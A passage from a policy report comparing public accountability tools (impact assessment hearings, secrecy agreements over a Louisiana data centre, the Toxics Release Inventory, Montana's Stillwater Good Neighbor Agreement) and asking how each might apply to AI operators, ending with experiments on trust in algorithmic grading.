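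Someone who simply does not want the project has nowhere useful to say so. Rohimah Ayub, who directs the department's assessment reviews, says that her office approves only the report and that opponents should take their objections to the authority that approves the project. That authority, the federal or state government, normally approves the project before the assessment begins. The department can prevent work from starting by rejecting the report, but the developer may revise and resubmit it any number of times. This does no harm if each revision makes the project safer, but if the revisions only improve the report, its eventual approval is weaker evidence of safety than an approval at the first attempt.

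### Nondisclosure agreements in Boyce

Officials negotiating a $3.6 billion data centre at Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, signed contracts that forbade them to tell residents what was planned. The data centre is for AI and other heavy computing. Its neighbours are affected by AI whether or not they use it, and they worry about their water supply and electricity bills. *In Louisiana, NDAs covered up a data center deal* (Hawkins, 2026) reconstructs the negotiations from public records. The developer, Applied Digital, signed nondisclosure agreements with the state's economic development agency in late 2024 and with the members of a local development board in January 2026. The board approved the deal in April, at a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced it in May, and residents confronted the board at a town hall in June.

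Some information about the project became public before it was approved. According to Rapides Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49* (2026), residents raised concerns about water and utility costs at a board meeting in February, two months before the approval. In March the newspaper named the company and reported that work on the site had begun. A resident following the board closely could have learned that a data centre was likely, though the head of the regional development organisation was telling the board there was no agreement yet. Others heard much later. A beekeeper whom Hawkins interviewed for his August report had found out only weeks before.

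At the June town hall, officials and company representatives said that a third party had studied the environmental effects and found them negligible, but admitted that they would not release the study. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes the jeers that followed. The residents were right to give this assurance little weight, because a developer with an alarming study could have made the same claim.

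Wes Cummins, the chief executive of Applied Digital, says his main reason for secrecy is that his company is publicly traded, so an official who knew of an unannounced project might break insider trading rules without realising it. He concedes that the secrecy agreements feel "sneaky" to people. Susan Bourgeois, who heads the state agency, spoke to Type Investigations (2026), a newsroom that investigated the practice across Louisiana. She said that companies also want to hide their plans from competitors, and that a company considering several states does not want one state to know what another is offering. She argues that the agreements make her agency more "forthcoming" because they let it bring more officials into the talks earlier.

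These are reasons to keep a project secret for a while, but they are poor reasons to withhold an environmental study in June, after the state had announced the project to everyone, including investors and competitors. Applied Digital has ended secrecy sooner elsewhere. One of its executives told North Dakota legislators that an agreement there lasted about six weeks, until the company began applying for permits (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). Even so, the transparency bill's sponsor said that people near the Harwood site learned of the project only six weeks before the company planned to break ground.

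Officials in West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, refused to sign any such agreements for a $10 billion data centre. They put the completed deal, the land appraisals and the agreements on water and power on the parish website. Residents still worry about water, noise and tax breaks, but they can compare what the developer says about water with what it has agreed to in writing.

The residents of Boyce objected mostly to being left out. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy who streamed the town hall online, says he is not against data centres and hopes for the jobs, but that "the information should have been available before decisions were made". Bourgeois responds to such complaints that a community that does not want data centres should zone against them in advance. Bruce Hamilton, a lawyer at Tulane University, replies that residents cannot reasonably legislate against every kind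 of development that might arrive. They would also have to decide without knowing how much water a particular project would use or how much tax it would pay.

### The bills against secrecy

Boyce is not unusual. In Virginia, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found nondisclosure agreements in at least 25 of the 31 data centre projects they surveyed. By August 2026, legislators in more than a dozen states had introduced bills to prohibit the agreements. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reports that only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure by then. That month, Pennsylvania's governor banned the agreements for state agencies under his control. In October, the New Jersey Senate passed a ban, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026).

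The proposals differ in how they would treat violations. A Utah bill (Utah Legislature, 2026, *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments*) would void the agreements and require the authorities to publish any they had signed. A North Dakota bill would have let agencies revoke a developer's permit. Its supporters said the state's existing open records law had little force, while the governor objected that it made no sense to punish a company because an official had broken the law. Lawmakers rejected the ban in September (Carmenaty, 2026, *ND lawmakers reject ban on data center non-disclosure agreements*).

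A ban on secrecy agreements might not achieve much by itself. Wisconsin Watch investigated seven large data centre projects in Wisconsin and found that local officials had signed secrecy agreements for four of them. Officials had also kept the other three quiet. In DeForest, a suburb of Madison, they worked on a $12 billion proposal for months before announcing it. Officials who are free to speak may still prefer to wait until the deal is done, so requiring plans to be published by a certain date would help residents more than a ban would.

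### Why late consultation becomes a formality

Late consultation can be tokenistic even if the officials are sincere. Early in a project, moving a road or choosing another site costs little. Once the developer has bought land and signed contracts, and politicians have promised jobs, an objection that would have changed the plan at the start may no longer be enough to change it. When residents spoke at the February meeting near Boyce, Applied Digital had already paid $26.9 million for the land. Pat Garofalo, who studies economic development deals at the American Economic Liberties Project, says of announcements of such deals that the public enters the process "after they're no longer allowed to participate in it".

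The Malaysian consultants' examples fit this explanation. One of them added a plan to widen a river after local people warned of floods, and another proposed a wall to reduce noise. Both changes came from conversations held while the consultants were still writing. The changes were small, and the consultants who reported them had an interest in defending their profession, but the thousands of people who protested against the finished Lynas assessment could point to less.

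*The effectiveness of public participation in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Mnengwane, 2014), a South African study, is more favourable about public participation in general. Mnengwane surveyed members of the public, assessment consultants and government officials, and evaluated three projects. He concluded that participation was not purely a formality and did improve decisions. The survey recorded opinions, and consultants and officials have a reason to think well of a process they run, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of plans before and after consultation. It is still some evidence that not every hearing is a sham. However, the study also found widespread concern about how alternatives were selected, a choice developers make early.

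The best time to consult people is after the developer has described the project and its likely effects but before anyone has spent or promised much. Any earlier, residents would have no claim to check, as at the American notice of intent. Bourgeois's advice about zoning has the same problem. India's rules come close to this timing for a new plant, but for an expansion like the one at Chhabra, the company took the land and built the first plant long before the hearing.

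### The five questions

| | Chhabra | Lynas | Boyce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Poor: residents struggled to get the documents | Wide: about 4,000 comments | Poor: rumours and board meetings until May |
| Timing | Before clearance | Usually after the government has approved the project | Town hall after the deal |
| Checkability | Poor | Better, for readers with expertise | None for the environmental study |
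| Influence | None reported by July 2025 | Through technical comments only | None reported |
| Remedy | Slow and costly court cases | Conditions on the approval | Mainly the next election |

The Chhabra and Lynas processes count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, whereas the people of Boyce were mostly just informed. Some decisions about a Louisiana data centre remain open after the deal is made. State environmental permits for major facilities require a comment period, and an elected commission must approve the supply of electricity to the largest users. But in December 2025 the commission adopted a faster procedure for power plants that serve such projects, and the governor had already ordered state agencies to speed up their permits.

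Remedies deserve more attention than they usually get in arguments about hearings. Kapoor and Dinesh say that India has no clear way to appeal against a badly run hearing, and that people who go to court face a long and difficult case. In their most encouraging example, nobody consulted villagers in the Kutch district of Gujarat before wind energy companies arrived, but the villagers used an existing complaints procedure to regain access to their common land. Villagers in Himachal Pradesh used their rights under a self-government law for tribal areas to negotiate a contract with a hydropower company before the project went ahead. They had far more influence than anyone at Chhabra, but most of the contract's conditions remain unfulfilled.

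## The US Toxics Release Inventory: publishing emissions data by factory

Since the late 1980s, the Toxics Release Inventory has required factories in the United States to publish how many pounds of each toxic chemical they release every year. This gives neighbours the kind of facts that villagers at the hearings in India often lacked, but unlike the hearings, the inventory gives them no chance to comment. Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, though economists still disagree about how much of that fall disclosure caused.

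### What a factory must report

In December 1984, a cloud of toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious release the next year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the inventory, cites these accidents as the background to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The Act mainly helped communities prepare for such accidents, and Congress added the inventory at the last minute. According to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest, because publishing figures seemed weak compared with legal limits and strict penalties.

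The inventory covers routine releases, which are mostly intentional and legal. Under the original rules, a manufacturer with at least ten full-time employees had to report any listed chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. For each chemical, the factory completes a standard form with its name and address and the pounds released to air, water and land. According to EPA's *Reporting for TRI Facilities*, factories must submit data for each calendar year by the following July 1, and the agency then publishes them. About 23,000 factories reported for 1999.

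### Investors

The EPA published the first figures on June 19, 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day, after accounting for movements in the market as a whole. This suggests that the figures gave investors new information. Journalists were also more likely to write about a company the more pollution it had released.

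*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. This is the best-known evidence that disclosure worked, but it is a correlation. The firms that lost most may have been those with unexpectedly dirty factories, which could have had the cheapest reductions still to make and the greatest risk of action by regulators. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) says that researchers did not fully understand the mechanism. It cites studies of events such as oil spills in which share prices fell only by about the expected cost of penalties and clean-up, with no further loss for a damaged reputation.

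Share prices cannot be the whole explanation. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel compared how thousands of plants responded when the EPA added hundreds of chemicals to the list. Plants owned by private firms, which have no share price to protect, improved faster than those owned by publicly traded firms. But investors can make a difference when they set out to. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) found that companies targeted by environmental activist investors spent more on controlling pollution and cut their toxic releases. Air quality within a mile of the plants also improved, so the reported reductions were real.

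### Neighbours

Bui and Mayer, in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, found no sign in Massachusetts between 1987 and 1992 that house prices responded to the figures, or that the communities best able to organise won the largest reductions. One would expect both if neighbours drove the decline. Their estimates ruled out even large declines in releases raising house prices by more than 0.5%.

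Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari (2003), in *Information Regulation*, used more detailed data on 40,863 home sales around Philadelphia in the year before and the year after the first release. They added up the emissions in quarter-mile rings around each home. Prices did respond to the new information about factories within a mile of the home, except those very close to it. Perhaps people living beside a factory already knew what it was like. Sanders also found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when the EPA later added more data to the inventory.

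So some home buyers paid attention, but there is little sign that they forced factories to change. Organised groups may have done more. Cohen cites a study in which states with more members of environmental organisations had larger reductions in emissions, although those states may also have had stricter regulators.

### A better test: fracking wells

Nobody kept systematic records of toxic releases before the inventory began. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* points out that data exist only for plants that have to report, so researchers also have no comparison group. They therefore cannot tell how far releases would have fallen without disclosure.

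Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, provides a better test. Companies pump fluid into deep rock to release oil and gas, and large amounts of salty wastewater come back up. Between 2010 and 2015, states started requiring companies, at different times, to publish the location, operator and fluid ingredients of each new well. Public agencies and researchers had been measuring salts in rivers all along, so the test does not depend on what companies reported.

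Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, used 325,351 water readings from 16 states between 2006 and 2019. They calculated the change in salt concentrations in areas with fracking after a state's law took effect, and subtracted the change in nearby areas without fracking. Concentrations fell by 9% to 14%, and by about 17% when the comparison areas were on higher ground, where pollution from the wells was less likely to reach them. The result for bromide, one of the four salts, was not statistically significant by itself. Areas with only conventional drilling, to which the laws did not apply, showed no significant improvement. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but over 90% of the reduction came from less pollution per well. Spills became less frequent in the four states that had data on them.

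The benefit to health is less certain. Earlier work by the same researchers found that fracking raised salt concentrations, but only to levels well below the limits for toxicity. Bonetti and colleagues still consider the reductions ecologically meaningful.

Companies had to list the chemicals they pumped into the wells, but not what was in the wastewater, which is where the salts come from. The water improved about as much where companies changed their chemical mixture a lot as where they changed it little. They seem to have become more careful with the wastewater because outsiders now knew who was drilling and where. After the laws took effect, local newspapers published more about fracking's environmental effects, protests became more common and local groups reported more volunteers. The water improved more in places that already had a local newspaper or environmental group. Those places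 may differ in other ways, but the timing and location of the improvements both support the idea that public pressure caused them.

### What the 46% fall leaves out

The fracking results make it more plausible that the inventory also reduced pollution, but they do not show by how much. According to Graham and Miller, reported releases fell 46% from 1988 to 1999, with a drop of 37% in the first five years and only 10% in the next five. EPA officials thought that factories had made the cheap changes first, and that a growing economy then made further reductions harder.

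Other causes contributed to the fall in releases. New federal controls on toxic air pollution followed the Clean Air Act of 1990, and releases to air fell by 61%. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the reduction in discharges to surface water. One had closed, one had cut production because of weak demand, and one had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* found that the fall in toxic releases at oil refineries was largely a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants.

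Factories also report their own releases, and they may estimate them with an emission factor, a standard rate of pollution for a given activity, instead of measuring them. EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting (Form R)* lists a new emission factor and a recalculation among the accepted reasons for revising a report. Either can lower a factory's reported figure without changing what it releases. The EPA can fine factories for errors they could have avoided, but this deters lying more than it deters choosing a favourable estimation method.

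Rule changes also distort the totals. The EPA made several heavily polluting industries start reporting in 1998, as Moulton, Sanders and Wentland describe, and published their data in 2000. In 2001 it lowered the reporting threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, according to the Mercatus Center, which complained that the agency had never properly examined the inventory's effects. Anyone comparing raw totals across these years would see increases that never happened. The 46% figure avoids this problem because it covers only the industries and chemicals that were on the list throughout.

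Even a real fall in pounds may not reduce the danger much. Suppose a factory releases 100,000 pounds of a solvent and 100 pounds of a chemical that is 10,000 times as toxic per pound. If it halves the solvent, its total releases fall by about 50%. Weighted by toxicity, they fall from 1,100,000 units to 1,050,000, a drop of less than 5%. The actual record is mixed. Between 1995 and 1999, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16%, more than twice as fast as total releases, but releases of styrene and formaldehyde, two of the three carcinogens released in the largest amounts, rose by more than 20%. Doshi and colleagues found that large firms cut their overall emissions without significantly reducing the particularly harmful ones.

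### People who read the figures for others

Few residents looked up a factory in the EPA's database. Bui and Mayer think that most households learned about the figures from the media. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* named major polluters in Pennsylvania the day after the first release, and other newspapers printed similar rankings. Reporters could rank factories because every factory had filled in the same form. A factory's own statement that it released 40,000 pounds of a solvent would mean little to most readers, but they can easily understand that it released more than any other factory in the county, or more than it did the year before.

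In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that let anyone with a postcode make such comparisons. It combined the inventory with data on toxicity and exposure, ranked local polluters and let users send a ready-written message to a company's president. Bill Pease, a toxicologist and former community organiser, thought of the site after people inundated him with requests to explain the government's data. It cost about $450,000 to build. Almost immediately, the president of the chemical manufacturers' association warned its members that they would have to cut releases further.

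Corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they also watched competitors' disclosures to see how their own firm ranked. Because the figures come out every year, companies can show that they have improved, and others can see when they fall behind. Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari cite evidence that in the years after 1989, share prices did particularly badly at firms whose record worsened relative to others.

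However, intermediaries need to know more than how many pounds of a chemical a factory releases to judge the danger. People living near plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, which causes cancer, asked Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists how much it raised their risk. She mapped 23 plants that contributed to elevated risk, using the cancer risk estimates that the EPA published with its national air pollution data. Campaigners used the map to press for tighter limits. Mulkey (2026) reports in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the agency left the estimates out of its latest update but still publishes the raw pollution figures. Someone like Minovi would now have to calculate the risks herself.

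Relying on intermediaries also favours places that have them. In the fracking study, public pressure rose more in counties with wealthier and better-educated households. Bui and Mayer found that poorer, blue-collar areas were more likely to have toxic emissions, and that emissions fell more in areas with expensive houses.

### The five questions

The inventory reaches most residents only through intermediaries. Its figures describe pollution that people have already breathed, and Cohen wrote in 2001 that the EPA could take up to 18 months to release them. The figures can still affect the next year's emissions or a factory's application for a new permit.

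Outsiders can check some of the claims by measuring the air or water themselves. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), working with two research groups, measured ethylene oxide at three homes in Port Neches and Groves, Texas. The five-day averages were 4 to 16 times the concentration that corresponds to the EPA's upper limit for acceptable lifetime cancer risk. Five days is a short period for estimating lifetime exposure, and the concentration at a house does not show how much each factory released. The project did not need any company's permission to take the measurements, but most neighbourhoods could not do this alone because it required specialist equipment and philanthropic funding.

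The inventory gives residents no formal influence over a factory, which may ignore them. Even so, the fracking study is firmer evidence that public pressure reduced harm than any study of comment periods. The remedy is weak because, although a factory can be liable for a false report, the inventory gives its neighbours no claim to compensation for a legal release that it reports accurately.

### An inventory for AI

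An inventory for AI would need a harm that operators can count, a named source for each harm, and the same format for every operator and every year. Published crash data for driverless taxis come close, because crashes are countable and each car has a known operator. The audits of hiring software that employers in New York City must post all cover the same subject, but they do not count the people whom the software wrongly rejected.

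The main difficulty is counting the harms. A pound of benzene is the same amount everywhere, but a welfare office can't report how many people it wrongly refused unless it knows which refusals were mistakes. It could report how many of its decisions were overturned on appeal, but it could then lower that number by making appeals harder. A total of different harms would be even less meaningful than a total of pounds of different chemicals, because toxicologists can at least estimate how dangerous each chemical is.

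A factory has an address, so it is easier to identify than the operator of an AI agent that writes to strangers without saying who sent it. Even when the operator is known, one company may have built the model, another adapted it and a third deployed it, and lawmakers would have to decide which of them reports. Delays in publishing the data would also matter more for AI. Factories change their equipment slowly, but a developer may replace a model several times in 18 months, so the published figures could describe a system that is no longer in use.

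The fracking laws suggest a more modest approach, which is a public register of which AI systems are in use, where, and who operates them. This might make operators more careful even about harms that the register does not record, but only if someone could discover those harms independently. Local groups could test a stream near a well, and the German journalists tested hiring software in a similar way by adding a bookcase to an interview video. Testing a welfare office's fraud score from outside is much harder, because the tester would have to submit false applications.

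## The Stillwater mine agreement in Montana: assurances as a binding contract

Americans can use the Toxics Release Inventory to look up what a nearby factory released last year, but it gives them no way to make the factory release less. People who live near two platinum and palladium mines in Montana have had more power since May 8, 2000, when three local groups and the Stillwater Mining Company signed the *Good Neighbor Agreement* (2000). The groups can enforce this contract in court. It requires the company to share its data, pay for experts whom the groups choose, and act when pollution reaches agreed levels.

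### From lawsuits to a contract

The Stillwater and East Boulder mines each lie near a river that farms and trout fishing depend on. Ranchers, farmers and conservationists founded Northern Plains Resource Council in 1972. It has an affiliate near each mine, the Stillwater Protective Association and the Cottonwood Resource Council. In 1992 Northern Plains and Cottonwood sued the state over an exemption that would have let the proposed East Boulder mine degrade the river. The legislature then weakened the law the groups relied on, and the case ended in 1995 without a ruling on the main issue.

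The groups also testified at hearings and commented on the draft impact statement for an expansion of the Stillwater Mine, but state and federal agencies approved the expansion in November 1998. The groups sued again in February 1999. Northern Plains Resource Council's *The Story of the Good Neighbor Agreement* describes how members then met around a rancher's kitchen table and decided to write to the company, proposing to talk as neighbours. To their surprise, the company agreed within two weeks.

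World Resources Institute's *Community Benefits Snapshot*, which draws on interviews with both sides, reports that the company's chief executive, Bill Nettles, negotiated because he wanted to avoid the delays a lawsuit could cause. Other mining companies pressed him not to. The groups brought in a professional negotiator to train them, and spent at least 3,000 hours of staff time and $63,000 on consultants during almost a year of closed-door talks. Near the end they walked out because the company had broken a ground rule by bringing a lawyer, but they came back a few days later.

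In exchange for the contract, the groups dropped their lawsuit permanently. The contract still allows them to sue over new permits, although Northern Plains describes them as having given up that option. If they sue, the company can suspend the relevant parts of the contract, and those parts end if the case is still unresolved after 18 months. The groups can comment on permits and testify at hearings without this risk.

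### What the company promised

Each mine has an oversight committee with two members from the company and two from the groups. It decides by majority, so neither side can outvote the other. If the members cannot agree within 120 days, either side can take the dispute to arbitration. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two pick a third. The panel's decision binds the company only up to a cost limit, for example $1 million a year for disputes about new technology or $100,000 a year per mine for disputes about water monitoring. Beyond that limit, the groups are entitled only to present to the company's board.

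The company also pays for the groups' consultants, water sampling and administration. It agreed to pay up to $135,000 a year, or $270,000 over the first two years, and since then the two sides have negotiated a budget annually. Adjusted for inflation, as the contract requires, the limit would have been roughly $240,000 in 2024, but World Resources Institute puts the approved budget for that year at about $523,000. Other clauses may cover some of the difference, but the company might be able to refuse to pay the rest. The groups' experts are more independent than consultants the company hires, but they still have some reason to keep it satisfied.

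Those experts can see almost everything, because the company must give the groups' representatives all data and reports produced under the contract, including any that contain trade secrets. Two named consultants have signed confidentiality agreements, and the groups must pay between $1,000 and $10,000 for each leak. Information that is not a trade secret or similarly sensitive is public.

The groups' own consultants, or an outsider whom both sides accept, carry out environmental audits. The company pays up to $30,000 for each one. If a study needs an outside expert and the sides cannot agree on one, each side nominates three people and strikes out up to two of the other's choices, and they then draw a name from those left. The company must immediately fix any violation of environmental law that the auditors find, and the committee decides what to do about their other recommendations. Auditors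 examined the Stillwater Mine in 2002 and did a smaller audit of East Boulder in 2003, and the groups can call for further audits only once every five years.

The whole contract binds later owners. The company had to file a summary of it in county land records so that any buyer would know about it. The contract lasts until mining has stopped, the company has restored the land, and the water it discharges has returned to its pre-mining quality, unless one side ends the contract earlier for a reason it allows.

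### A rising reading at a monitoring well

Suppose a sample from a well downhill from the East Boulder Mine contains more nitrogen than last year's. Nitrogen feeds algae, which can harm other life in the river. The company's staff probably took the sample, but they had to give the groups at least 72 hours' notice, and the groups could watch and collect a duplicate. The groups can also take their own samples, usually with a day's notice. The result goes into a database the groups can read, and the company can never classify it as confidential. Before each committee meeting, the groups' consultants work with the company on a report of any readings that have passed a trigger level.

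What happens next depends on how high the reading is:

- Tier 1: the company carries out the corrective measures that the committee approves, unless it has already restored the water.
- Tier 2: an outside expert evaluates the problem, and the company must promptly start on the measures that the committee approves, at a cost of up to $500,000 a year.
- Tier 3: the company must start on the recommended measures within 30 days of the expert's final report. The main text of the contract sets no limit on the cost, but an appendix applies the $500,000 limit here too.

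The aim is to return the water to its quality before mining, which is a stricter standard than the legal limits.

If the company's two committee members rejected the expert's recommendations, the groups would have to wait 120 days before the disagreement counted as a dispute. They would then have 30 days to demand arbitration, and the panel would have 180 days to decide, so a binding decision could take 330 days. Either side could ask a court for a temporary order in the meantime.

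The groups can usually tell the public about the reading straight away. But if it shows that the company has broken the contract, they may have to keep quiet for 60 days while the company fixes the problem under a plan the committee has approved. They do not have to wait if the company has made the same mistake before or has broken environmental law.

### What happened to the nitrogen

Nitrogen did rise at East Boulder. The best independent account is the Montana Department of Environmental Quality's 2025 *Response to Comments* on the mine's discharge permit. The company first identified an upward trend in its wells in 2007, and it exceeded its permit's groundwater limit 21 times between 2008 and 2010. The contract was already in force, but according to Northern Plains Resource Council, the contract's original protections were for surface water. The parties did not add a response plan for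 groundwater at East Boulder until 2014, and they replaced it with a broader one several years later.

Zuzulock (2022), the groups' technical adviser, notes in *Good Neighbor Agreement Water Resources Adaptive Management Plan Development and Implementation* that the modelling for the original permits had not predicted this seepage. The official assurance was therefore wrong. An impact statement would have been finished years before anyone discovered the error, whereas the contract let the groups and the company write new rules, even if it took them a long time.

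The state's figures for the nitrogen in the mine's treated water and sewage show a large improvement:

| Period | Average load, pounds a day | Highest monthly load, pounds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 54 | 185 |
| 2005–2010 | 13 | 91 |
| 2010–2015 | 9.1 | 31 |
| 2015–2021 | 17 | 38 |
| 2021–2023 | 6.8 | 16 |
| 2023–May 2025 | 5.2 | 13 |
| June–October 2025 | 6.1 | 12 |

The average fell by about 90%, though it nearly doubled for a while after 2015. The state had to estimate the figures for the years before late 2015 from a narrower measurement. The table also leaves out nitrogen that seeps from waste rock and from tailings, the crushed rock left after processing. The groups quote an estimate in their comments of 9.5 to 12 pounds a day for this seepage, which is more than the mine now discharges through its treatment plant and sewage system together.

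The department concluded that the discharge had measurably affected life in the river between 2000 and 2017, but not since. The groups' advisers objected that any damage before 2009 was unlikely to be the mine's fault. The department disagreed, citing raised nitrogen levels in the groundwater below the mine as early as 2000. It is odd that the community's advisers blamed the mine less than the regulator did. They may have read the data differently, but they may also have become more willing to accept the company's view after two decades of working with a company that pays their fees.

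### How much credit the contract deserves

The contract's effect is hard to separate from that of state regulation. The company upgraded its treatment plant several times, but it also had permit limits to meet, and nobody has compared the mine with a similar one that had no such contract. The company lined its waste rock piles in 2015 to keep nitrogen out of the river, which the World Resources Institute attributes to the contract's technology committee. Everyone the institute interviewed said the mine's buses and limits on private cars had significantly reduced accidents and congestion on country roads.

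The institute also counts 24 years without arbitration or environmental litigation as a strength. The lack of litigation is weak evidence that the mines were clean, because the groups risked losing parts of the contract if they sued over a permit. That gave them a strong reason not to sue, even when they had a good case. The lack of arbitration is somewhat more encouraging, because they could demand it without that risk.

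The most thorough outside evaluation is an old one, *Evaluating the Use of Good Neighbor Agreements for Environmental and Community Protection* (Kenney, Stohs and colleagues, 2004). It covered 11 agreements between companies and their neighbours and judged them generally quite effective in the right circumstances. However, Northern Plains commissioned the work, and the researchers spoke to community groups but not to companies. They also called the Stillwater agreement atypical because it was unusually complex and the groups had put so much into it, so its record is weak evidence of what a simpler agreement could do.

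### The disputes over expansion

In late 2023 the Forest Service and the state backed a plan to extend the life of the East Boulder Mine with new storage for tailings and waste rock, Mining Connection reported. The company must involve the groups early in such plans and show them its draft permit application. The groups must show the company their comments before sending them to the regulators, and they cannot veto an expansion. Betsy Baxter, a former rancher who lives beside the East Boulder River, said the contract gives residents no way to "stomp our foot and say 'no more'", according to MiningSee.

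The contract has not made the groups take the company's side on permits. Under the mine's 2023 permit, the limit on nitrogen was to fall from 32 pounds a day to 15.1 and then to 10.1. In May 2025 the legislature repealed the numerical standards behind these limits. The company asked to keep the limit at 32, arguing that more water would flow into the mine as it deepened and could carry up to 31.7 pounds a day. The groups' advisers, by contrast, pressed the state to justify how a limit based on current performance could protect the river as well as the old standards did. The Montana Department of Environmental Quality set the limit at 16 pounds from December 30, 2025, and noted that the company had met the 15.1-pound limit in every month that the 32-pound limit applied.

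This was the second time Montana's legislature had weakened water law during a dispute over the East Boulder Mine. In 1995 the change undermined the groups' whole case. By 2025 they also had a contract that uses the water's quality before mining as its baseline, and the legislature cannot change that baseline by rewriting its standards.

### Leverage, volunteers and representation

The groups got the contract because they could delay the mine. Villagers at Chhabra and residents of Boyce could not make a comparable threat. Jerry Iverson, a rancher who helped negotiate, says in Climate and Community Institute's *Enduring mining oversight and mitigation through a focused Good Neighbor Agreement* that the groups had to be "a sufficient threat to the company". Other communities may find it harder to pose such a threat now that the Seven County decision has made federal courts more deferential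 to agencies, although the Stillwater lawsuit relied on state law. A lawsuit may not be the only way to get a company to negotiate. TriplePundit's *Rural Montanans Are Reckoning with the Global Mineral Boom* (2026) describes how White Sulphur Springs, another Montana town, secured a place in negotiations before a mine had its permits.

The work is also exhausting. The World Resources Institute reports that volunteers on the oversight committees each spend as much as 10 to 20 hours a week on it. For four volunteers, that could add up to two full-time jobs. The company pays for a manager and an administrator at Northern Plains, as well as the technical advisers, but the volunteers still have to understand the advice and decide how to vote.

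A more basic objection is that three organisations agreed rules that affect everyone in two valleys. Nobody elected them, and other residents could not attend the talks. The negotiators did not claim to represent the public. Paul Hawks, the rancher who had hosted their meetings, told the Climate and Community Institute that much of the county opposed the groups for fear of losing jobs at the mine. Iverson thinks that a broader coalition would have diluted the groups' demands, and he may be right. Cleaner rivers benefit people who were not in the talks, including those who opposed the groups. But a miner who must take a bus to work, or a family that would have liked company housing in the valley, may not have wanted what the groups negotiated.

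### The five questions

The contract's assurances reach the groups' representatives very well, and other residents less directly, through published audits and meeting summaries. The contract came late in one respect, because regulators had already approved both mines when the parties signed it. For later changes, however, the company must consult the groups at least three months before it applies for a permit. The company's claims are far easier to check than those in an impact statement or the toxics inventory, because the groups can enter the site, take samples and have their own experts study the results.

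The groups have strong influence over how the company mines but little over whether it mines. They also have an unusually good remedy, because a court can order the company to do what it promised. But the contract expressly gives no rights to anyone else, so a rancher outside the groups whose well the mine polluted could not use it to make a claim.

### Could an AI operator sign one?

The contract works partly because a mine cannot move. Its neighbours are known, and whoever owns it must deal with them for decades. A data centre meets these conditions, but the software running in it usually does not. A city that uses software to score welfare applicants comes close, because the applicants live in one place and the city will still be there in twenty years. A software agent that writes to strangers is furthest from meeting them, because nobody knows in advance whom it will contact, so nobody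 can negotiate on those people's behalf.

Even a city may change its software often, so a contract would have to cover any system the city uses to score applicants, whoever supplies it, much as the Montana contract binds whoever owns the mines. This matters for companies too, because their owners change. Stillwater has had several owners, and the current one, Sibanye-Stillwater, announced hundreds of layoffs in 2024 when palladium prices fell. It was still there in October 2026, when it agreed a three-year contract with about 420 union workers (Lloyd, 2026, *Union representing Sibanye-Stillwater mine workers ends strike*). An AI start-up might not survive as long, and it has no mine for a successor to take over.

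Several clauses would transfer fairly easily. Applicants' organisations could choose experts at the city's expense, and those experts could sign confidentiality agreements to examine software that the supplier considers a trade secret. The organisations could have the right to run test cases through the system, just as the Montana groups can take their own water samples, so they would not need to submit false applications. The parties could set trigger levels for wrongful refusals, with the error rate of human caseworkers as the baseline. But the city would have to measure that rate before it introduced the software, and an independent reviewer would have to recheck a sample of decisions to find the errors.

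Leverage would be the hardest part to reproduce. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients could object to the city's fraud algorithm but had no veto. To get a contract like Stillwater's, applicants would need a credible lawsuit, or a law that forbids a city to use such a system until it reaches an agreement with them.

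## Experiments on how people judge automated decisions made about them

Few people affected by software have a contract like Stillwater's. A rejected applicant usually gets at most a short explanation and perhaps a right to appeal. Many researchers have run experiments on how such assurances change people's opinion of a decision. They mostly measure perceived fairness, or how fair people say the process was. Calibrated trust is a stricter standard because it requires people to rate a good system higher than a bad one. An experiment can test for it only if some participants face a better system than others, and most early experiments used a single system.

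### Grades and loans

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 learners on an online course whose own grades were at stake. Each had written an essay for classmates to grade, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate markers. The learners received their adjusted grade with one of three amounts of information, assigned at random. The low-information group read one sentence describing the adjusted grade as the grade from their peers. The medium group read a short account of how the algorithm corrected for bias. The high group read the same account and also saw each classmate's grade and the adjustments.

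The learners rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the grade they received.

| Information | Trust, disappointed learners | Trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|
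| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

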